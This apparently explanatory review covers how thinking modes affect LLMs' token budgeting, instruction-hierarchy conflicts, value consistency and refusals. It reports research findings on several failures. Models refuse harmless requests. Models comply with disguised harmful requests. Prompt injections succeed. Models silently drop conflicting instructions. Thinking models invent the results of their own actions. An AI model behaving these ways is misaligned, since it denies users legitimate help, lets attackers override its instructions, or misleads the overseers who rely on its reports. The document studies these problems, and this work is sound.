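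DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly tested pairs of switches when there were few switches, and shifted towards ruling out pairs as the number grew. They shifted less often, or hardly at all, when the outcome depended on whether the two switches differed (XOR) or matched (XNOR). The researchers argue that the models were right to keep testing pairs under these rules, because a single trial rules out fewer of them. Nobody had explicitly rewarded the models for saving tokens, so the researchers conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself.

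The change of method is interesting, but the conclusion is too strong. If switches are on half the time, a trial rules out an unrelated wrong pair with probability 1/2 under XOR, but only 3/8 under a rule that needs both switches to be on. XOR trials therefore rule out more pairs on average, so the models' preference needs another explanation. Crossing off pairs may be harder under XOR.

The experiment also gave models one problem at a time, with no other use for the tokens and every right answer worth the same. It shows that models adapt their method to the size of a problem. The exams test whether a model will leave a problem unfinished because another is worth more, and a model could adapt its method without being able to do that. Models without reasoning training also changed methods, so the effect doesn't depend on thinking mode.

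### Training a model to spend a shared budget

If models divide a budget badly because nothing in training rewarded them for doing it well, better training should help. Oh and Gobet describe one approach, by Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues, that builds the value of computation into the reward. For a question x, a right answer y and a trace z of l(z) tokens, the reward is

R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

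The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability of the right answer, and γ is a penalty per token. If a trace raises that probability from 20 to 80 per cent, the gain is log 4, about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the net reward is 0.39 for a 1,000-token trace and −0.61 for a 2,000-token trace. Models trained this way wrote shorter traces for easier problems. But the penalty is fixed, and when several questions share a budget, the right penalty for one depends on which others still need answers.

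*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly trained a model to work within a shared budget. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received three mathematics problems at once, ranging from easy to very hard, and had to answer them in the given order. Before each solution, it predicted whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or whether it should skip the problem. The researchers first fine-tuned it on examples, including skips for problems it never solved, then used reinforcement learning, awarding a point for a problem only if both the answer and the predicted length were correct.

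The table gives the average number of right answers out of three. The "hard early" papers put the hardest problem first. The middle row shows a version trained in two stages on right answers, without predictions.

| Training | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Hard early, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard early, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
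| Right answers only | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Right answers and predicted cost | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

In the hardest setting, the trained model scored 0.93, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.49. In one example, the trained model skipped a long geometry problem and used its tokens on the two easy problems that followed. The untrained model tended to use most of its tokens near the start.

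Better choices explain only part of the improvement. With 4,096 tokens, the model should rarely have to choose between three short problems, yet training still raised the mixed-order score from 0.68 to 1.14. That gain is almost as large as the one at 1,024 tokens, so much of the gain at 1,024 probably comes from better or more concise solutions. The evidence for learned prioritisation is stronger at 512 tokens with the hard problem first, where the gain is much larger. Predicting token use also helped only at 512 tokens. At 1,024, the version trained on right answers alone did slightly better.

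The model also never had to weigh one problem's value against another's. Zhao and colleagues later rescored the same outputs with 3 points for the hardest problem, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the easiest, and the trained model kept most of its advantage. But the model wasn't told about the points when it wrote those outputs, so the rescoring doesn't show whether it would change its choices to earn more points.

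### Raising the stakes on the same question

Most of these experiments change how hard a task is, or leave every task with the same value. Testing whether a model puts important work first requires changing a task's value while keeping its difficulty the same. Fan and colleagues did this by assigning new points to the same exam questions, and effort hardly changed when the points were random.

Exam points are an abstract reward, and a model might respond more to consequences that resemble real ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) makes this comparison using gambles. The model chooses between a risky and a certain number of tokens. The gamble stays the same, but in some versions the prompt specifies what the final number will determine: extra processors for later tasks, how strongly later responses are steered towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person at 10 dollars a token.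 The experiment measures how much risk the model takes but does not measure how long it thinks.

The same design would work for testing how a model divides its effort. An experimenter could put two equally difficult calculations in a list of jobs, describe one as practice and the other as a dose for a patient, and swap the descriptions in half the trials. Running the same weights with and without thinking, under one shared token budget, would then show whether thinking leads the model to use more of its tokens on the dose calculation, including when it comes last in the list.

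## Whether thinking changes which goal wins in a conflict

Even a model with enough tokens for every task can receive conflicting instructions. The company's assistant could not send the invitation by five and also wait for a manager who was away. Which instruction a model follows depends on how it ranks them, if it ranks them at all. Thinking might make the ranking steadier, change it, or just produce a longer justification for what the model would have done anyway.

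### What would count as a ranking

A model has a goal ranking if its choices between pairs of instructions fit a single order. If it follows the company's rule over the user's request, and the user's request over a note in a file, it should also follow the rule over the note. Changes unrelated to authority, such as rewording an instruction or moving it up the prompt, should not alter the order. The order should also guide the model's actions, so reasoning that puts the company's rule first is weak evidence of a ranking if the model then breaks that rule.

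Suppose the company's rule is still to wait for approval before sending the invitation, and the user still wants it sent by five. The model then opens a calendar file and finds a third instruction, to send it at nine tomorrow. An experimenter gives the model each pair of these instructions 100 times in each order. The table uses invented results to show how often the first instruction named in each row wins.

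| Pair | Direct, named first in prompt | Direct, named last | Thinking, named first | Thinking, named last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company against user | 20% | 80% | 78% | 82% |
| User against note | 20% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Company against note | 20% | 80% | 91% | 93% |

In direct mode, the model follows whichever instruction comes last in 80 per cent of runs, so each instruction wins half the time when averaged over both orders. In thinking mode, the order has little effect. The model follows the company over the user in 80 per cent of runs, the user over the note in 75 per cent, and the company over the note in 92 per cent.

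The thinking results also fit a stricter rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which each instruction i has a fixed strength s(i):

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

With strengths of 12 for the company, 3 for the user and 1 for the note, the predicted win rates are 80 per cent for the company over the user, 75 per cent for the user over the note and 92 per cent for the company over the note. In conflicts among all three, the company's predicted win rate is 12/16, or 75 per cent.

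An experimenter who used only one order could easily mistake an effect of position for a ranking of sources. Company rules usually come first in a prompt, then the user's message, then any files the model opens. In that order, the direct-mode model would obey a note in a file over the user, the user over the company, and the note over the company, each 80 per cent of the time. The model is only favouring whichever instruction comes later, but the results would look like a perfect ranking with the company at the bottom.

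### Moving the same instruction around the prompt

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the system message (the operator's standing instructions) outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. Tests of this hierarchy usually change several things at once, because a system message comes first, has its own role in the chat format and reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) moved each instruction between places without changing its wording.

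They used 1,080 short scenarios in which the instructions conflicted over one checkable choice, such as which folder to write a file to or how to capitalise data field names. Each instruction came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved note. They tested 14 open models, including 12 Qwen models with thinking off and on, and a program scored the replies. Most of their percentages cover only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

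Position had a large effect. The first of two instructions won 72 to 95 per cent of the time when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63 per cent when they came in separate messages. The next table compares two measures for six of the Qwen models. One is how often the later message won when user, tool and note instructions conflicted, with both orders tested. The other comes from a separate test in which each instruction had a priority number and the prompt included a rule that the lower number wins.

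| Model | Later message wins, thinking off | Later message wins, thinking on | Stated rule followed, thinking off | Stated rule followed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.4% | 82.1% | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1% | 81.5% | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5% | 74.8% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.6% | 61.8% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.8% | 72.6% | 67.9% | 93.6% |
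| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 67.0% | 67.4% | 75.7% | 95.4% |

Thinking made models clearly better at following a stated rule at every Qwen 3 size from 4 billion weights up and every Qwen 3.5 size from 2 billion up. Without a stated rule, it did little to reduce the effect of message order. Across all 12 Qwen models, the later message's win rate fell by about 3 percentage points on average, and in three models it rose slightly. The thinking and non-thinking modes also used different sampling settings, so some of these differences may not come from thinking.

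Thinking didn't consistently favour the operator either. When the operator's instruction came first in the system message, thinking raised its win rate at four of five Qwen 3 sizes, by 1 to 13 points. It lowered the rate at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, but only two of those drops held up in both halves when the researchers split the scenarios in two.

There is some evidence that thinking makes the source of an instruction matter more. Laddha and colleagues used the results of conflicts between two instructions to forecast the outcomes of conflicts among three or five, first using position alone and then adding a Luce strength for each source. At 10 of the 12 Qwen sizes, adding the source strengths improved the forecast more with thinking on than off. The effect was small. In the model where it helped most, the forecast gave the actual outcomes about 15 per cent more probability.

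Forecasts of this kind are needed because a model's choices between two conflicting instructions don't determine what it does when more than two conflict. For example, one model might choose at random among instructions from the company, the user and a note, while another ranks them in that order half the time and in the reverse order the other half. When any two of the instructions conflict, both models follow each one 50 per cent of the time. When all three conflict, the first model follows the user a third of the time, and the second never does.

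The results for stated rules look worse when the count includes replies that followed neither instruction. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the rule in 98.5 per cent of the replies that made a choice but in only 87.1 per cent of all usable replies. No model reliably reached 95 per cent by the broader count, even with just two priority levels.

In a keyword search, at most 2.92 per cent of any model's replies to paired instructions flagged the conflict between them or hedged, in either mode. The search may have missed unusual wording, but a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

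### Training models to reason about precedence

Telling a model to put system instructions before user instructions and training it to do so can both help when the two conflict. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested the prompt and the training separately on IHEval, a benchmark of instruction conflicts. They first ran models with thinking off, then with thinking on, and then with thinking on and a prompt to work out how the system and user instructions relate and give the system's priority. They then trained the models with that prompt in place.

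| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, rule stated | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

The largest model gained about 48 points from thinking and the stated rule, and less than 2 more from training. The smaller models gained most from training. A strong model can apply a rule once told it, but a weaker one may need training.

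Zheng and colleagues built their training data from 7,192 requests with requirements that a program can check, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of them to create conflicts. In one example, the system message asks for at least eight highlighted sections, while the rewritten user message asks for no special formatting. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that met the system message's requirement.

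Reasoning contributed to the gain. When the researchers trained and tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it scored 45.3 per cent on conflicts, slightly below the untrained model when it could think and was given the rule. On prompts without conflicts, it scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 89.9 for the version trained with reasoning. A version trained with reasoning but without conflicting examples scored 54.0 per cent on conflicts.

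Lengthening the trained Qwen3-8B's traces with budget forcing didn't significantly improve its score. After training, the model explicitly considered how the system and user instructions related in 92 per cent of its traces on conflicting prompts, up from 68 per cent before, as classified by a judge model. Together with the test without reasoning, this makes it plausible that those passages caused the better choices, but doesn't prove it.

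### Choosing the right task and then failing at it

A low score on a conflict test doesn't always mean the model chose the wrong instruction. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built conflicts between two whole tasks. For example, the system message might tell the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. Under each instruction, the other message is text to process. The correct response wraps the user's message in the tags without carrying out its request.

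Six models gave exactly the right output on 9.7 to 55.0 per cent of these problems. The researchers then sorted failures from nine models by whether the model went wrong in recognising both tasks, choosing between them or carrying out the right one. They judged this partly by what the model wrote about its own decision. In eight of the nine, 69 to 98 per cent of the analysed failures came at the last stage, where the model stated the right choice and then made a mistake in the text processing.

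This analysis left out replies that carried out the user's task perfectly, which are the clearest wrong choices. The published counts show roughly how many there were, assuming they all cover the same 9,544 problems. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 19.8 per cent, so it failed on about 7,650. The analysis covers 7,511 of those, so the omitted replies make up only about 2 per cent of its failures. The same subtraction leaves almost none for Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but about 2,200 of 5,500 failures, or 40 per cent, for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma was also the only one of the nine models whose analysed failures came mostly from not recognising the two tasks. So the main finding holds for most of these models, but Gemma often did the wrong task.

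Thinking could raise a score on such a test by helping the model reverse a string or count letters correctly, without changing which instruction it prioritizes. An experiment comparing thinking and non-thinking modes would therefore need to record which instruction the model chose to follow separately from whether it followed it correctly. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two modes.

They did show that models can learn to respect precedence without writing reasoning traces. They trained two models, with thinking disabled, to prefer the output that follows the system's task. They then measured each model's performance under conflict as a percentage of its performance without conflict, so a model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 75. On four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict, this score rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B.

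### Values in surveys and in advice

Some conflicts are between broad values rather than explicit instructions. Researchers often describe these values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes security, tradition and achievement. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to 106 models and placed the answers on Schwartz's scales. They also compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

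Reasoning shifted the average scores only slightly. Hedonism rose the most (0.056), followed by achievement (0.047), while power fell by 0.014. These shifts support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning "is not value-neutral".

They also measured how far the answers moved when the prompt described a pressure, such as economic hardship, social norms, hierarchy or risk to the community. A combined measure of these effects fell from 1.58 to 1.39 with reasoning. The paper reports this as an 8 per cent drop, but (1.58 − 1.39) / 1.58 is 12 per cent, which also matches the coefficient of 0.88 in the paper's model. Reasoning reduced the effect of the first three pressures by 10 to 14 per cent but increased the effect of risk to the community by 13 per cent.

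A model that strongly endorses a value in a survey may still set it aside when it has to act. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested for this gap with 4,941 personal dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of ten values. It then wrote advice either directly ("fast") or after a prompted four-step reasoning trace ("slow"). A judge model labelled the values in the advice.

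The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on a shared set of 500 dilemmas. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

The match got worse in three models and better in one. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that sounds principled but doesn't lead to matching behaviour. In GPT-4o's slow responses, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the advice.

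These results are weaker evidence than the name suggests. The scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so short advice can lose points for leaving out a value the model had endorsed. A model may also consider ambition in its trace and rightly find it irrelevant to the dilemma. The judge's agreement with human labels was good but far from perfect (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and the experiment used a prompted trace instead of a thinking-mode switch. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that reasoning reliably makes a model act on its stated values. The researchers also found that checking and rewriting the final advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

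### Refusing and complying

A harmful request conflicts with rules that the model learned in training, and a refusal means the model followed the rules over the request. Models can make the mistake of complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Better judgement should reduce both mistakes, whereas a general shift towards caution reduces the first and increases the second.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B with and without thinking on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Each model generated 32 responses per prompt in each mode. Four classifier models decided whether each response was a refusal, and the majority result across the 32 responses became the prompt's label.

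Between 70 and 97 per cent of prompts kept their label when thinking was on, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The changes in labels reduced one kind of mistake but not both. Thinking made the first three models too willing to comply and GPT-OSS-20B too ready to refuse. So thinking mostly changed how readily the models refused, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

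Whether the model would refuse or comply was usually settled early in the trace. A simple probe of the model's internal state at the first token predicted the outcome with 76 to 88 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also cut traces off after the first fifth and sampled several answers from each shortened trace. The variation among answers averaged below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means an even split between refusal and compliance. A trace scores 0.2 when about 95 per cent of its answers go the same way.

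Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces appeared to weigh both sides, switching at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71 to 92 per cent, had no significant effect on the answer. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer towards the side the text had switched to.

An early decision is fine when the right answer is obvious, but Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 87 per cent of the harmful ones, so it had many mistakes left to correct. Existing safety methods also mostly reduced either harmful compliance or wrongful refusals by increasing the other. One training method cut harmful compliance to 31 per cent but raised wrongful refusals from 6 to 45 per cent. The four models have at most about 20 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

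Zheng and colleagues' safety tests show a similar trade-off and suggest that thinking can help a model that otherwise refuses many harmless requests. Turning thinking on made all five of their models comply more often with disguised harmful requests. The rate rose from 78 to 87 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 3 to 30 per cent in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Without thinking, though, the larger model complied with only 61 per cent of harmless requests, and thinking raised that to 98 per cent.

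Thinking made all five models more resistant to prompt injections, which try to override instructions already in the prompt. The attack success rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 74 to 56 per cent. This may be because an injection test gives the model a written instruction to follow, while the harmful requests tested only what it had learned. Adding written safety rules and the reminder that system instructions come first lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance with disguised harmful requests from 87 to 64 per cent. The precedence training lowered compliance to 41 per cent, although it included no safety examples.

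### Measuring whether a model pursues its goal

A model may also fail to pursue a goal even when no other instruction competes with it. To separate this from a lack of ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that a model puts to use:

GD = (R actual − R random) / (R full − R random)

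R actual is the model's average result, R random is the result of random choices, and R full is the predicted result if the model used all its relevant abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres, and the model should reach 19 if it fully uses its skill at measuring blocks, which is tested separately. If its towers average 18 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 3/4.

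Most of the models scored below 1. They often measured blocks carefully when that was the whole task but took too few measurements when it was the first part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. The researchers also tried models with a thinking mode, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to evaluate systematically. So the measure can't yet show whether thinking mode makes a model more goal-directed.

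Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze, which is much like reordering a prompt, made no significant difference to its pursuit of the goal. But objects that only looked like goals could distract it. In mazes with a key but no door to open, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

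The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal states. Before reasoning, these states held more information about the maze's layout and moves further ahead, while after reasoning they held more about the next move. In this task, reasoning seems to have turned a known goal into an action, and there was no sign that it set a new goal.

### Where a model keeps its current goal

A transformer has no continuous state like the one that lets a person hold an intention in mind while acting. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for a representation of the goal inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it wrote programs whose two to four steps were listed in the prompt.

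Researchers found 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the next step before the model began to write it. When they fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation it was performing, its answer matched the coming step about 60 per cent of the time if the output came from the end of the previous line, and more than 90 per cent if it came from shortly before the step began. Copying the output from a Python program into a C++ program could make the model carry out the same operation in C++, so the heads encoded the aim of the step rather than its exact wording.

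The signal also lasted while the model wrote the step, even though the network can't carry an upper-layer state forward for long. The researchers propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in the prompt, compares it with what it has written and works out what remains, instead of carrying the signal forward. In support, they changed what these attention heads read from the task description halfway through a step, and the model switched to a different step.

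The model still wrote most steps correctly after the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, so other heads can do some of the same work. It failed sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. The instructions in these prompts never conflicted, but if models re-read conflicting instructions in the same way, which one they follow may depend on which one attention picks out each time. That could explain why position matters so much. A trace could then help if the model writes "the system's rule comes first" close to the answer, because it can read that decision in later passes instead of working it out again from the whole prompt.

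### Whether thinking applies a ranking or forms one

These experiments could mean that thinking helps a model apply a ranking of goals that its prompt or training already supplies, or that thinking leads the model to form a stable ranking of its own.

The first reading fits the largest effects. The priority numbers in Laddha and colleagues' experiment were arbitrary, so the ranking came entirely from the prompt, and thinking raised compliance with it by up to 26 points. Comparing two numbers and then acting on the result is also a short series of dependent steps, and on the computational view, written reasoning should help with those. When the prompt gave no rule, order still mattered nearly as much, and thinking raised the operator's win rate in one family of Qwen models and lowered it in another. The safety results also fit this reading, since thinking mostly shifted the balance between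 two kinds of mistake.

The best evidence for the second reading is that the source of an instruction predicted the winner slightly better with thinking on. But models can learn a ranking of sources in training, and thinking may only have made them apply it more often. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritise the system message, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the developer's instruction came before the ones it conflicted with, yet it won 63 and 76 per cent of those conflicts in the two gpt-oss models. The operator's instruction, in the same position, won at most 42 per cent in any Qwen model. The chat formats also differ, so training may not explain the whole gap.

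A test of the second reading would need sources that neither the model's prompt nor its training had ranked, such as two departments with invented names and equal authority. The result would support that reading only if the model's ranking stayed the same across changes in wording and position with thinking on, but varied with thinking off. Even a consistent ranking might come from associations with the names, so the experimenter would also have to swap the names between departments.
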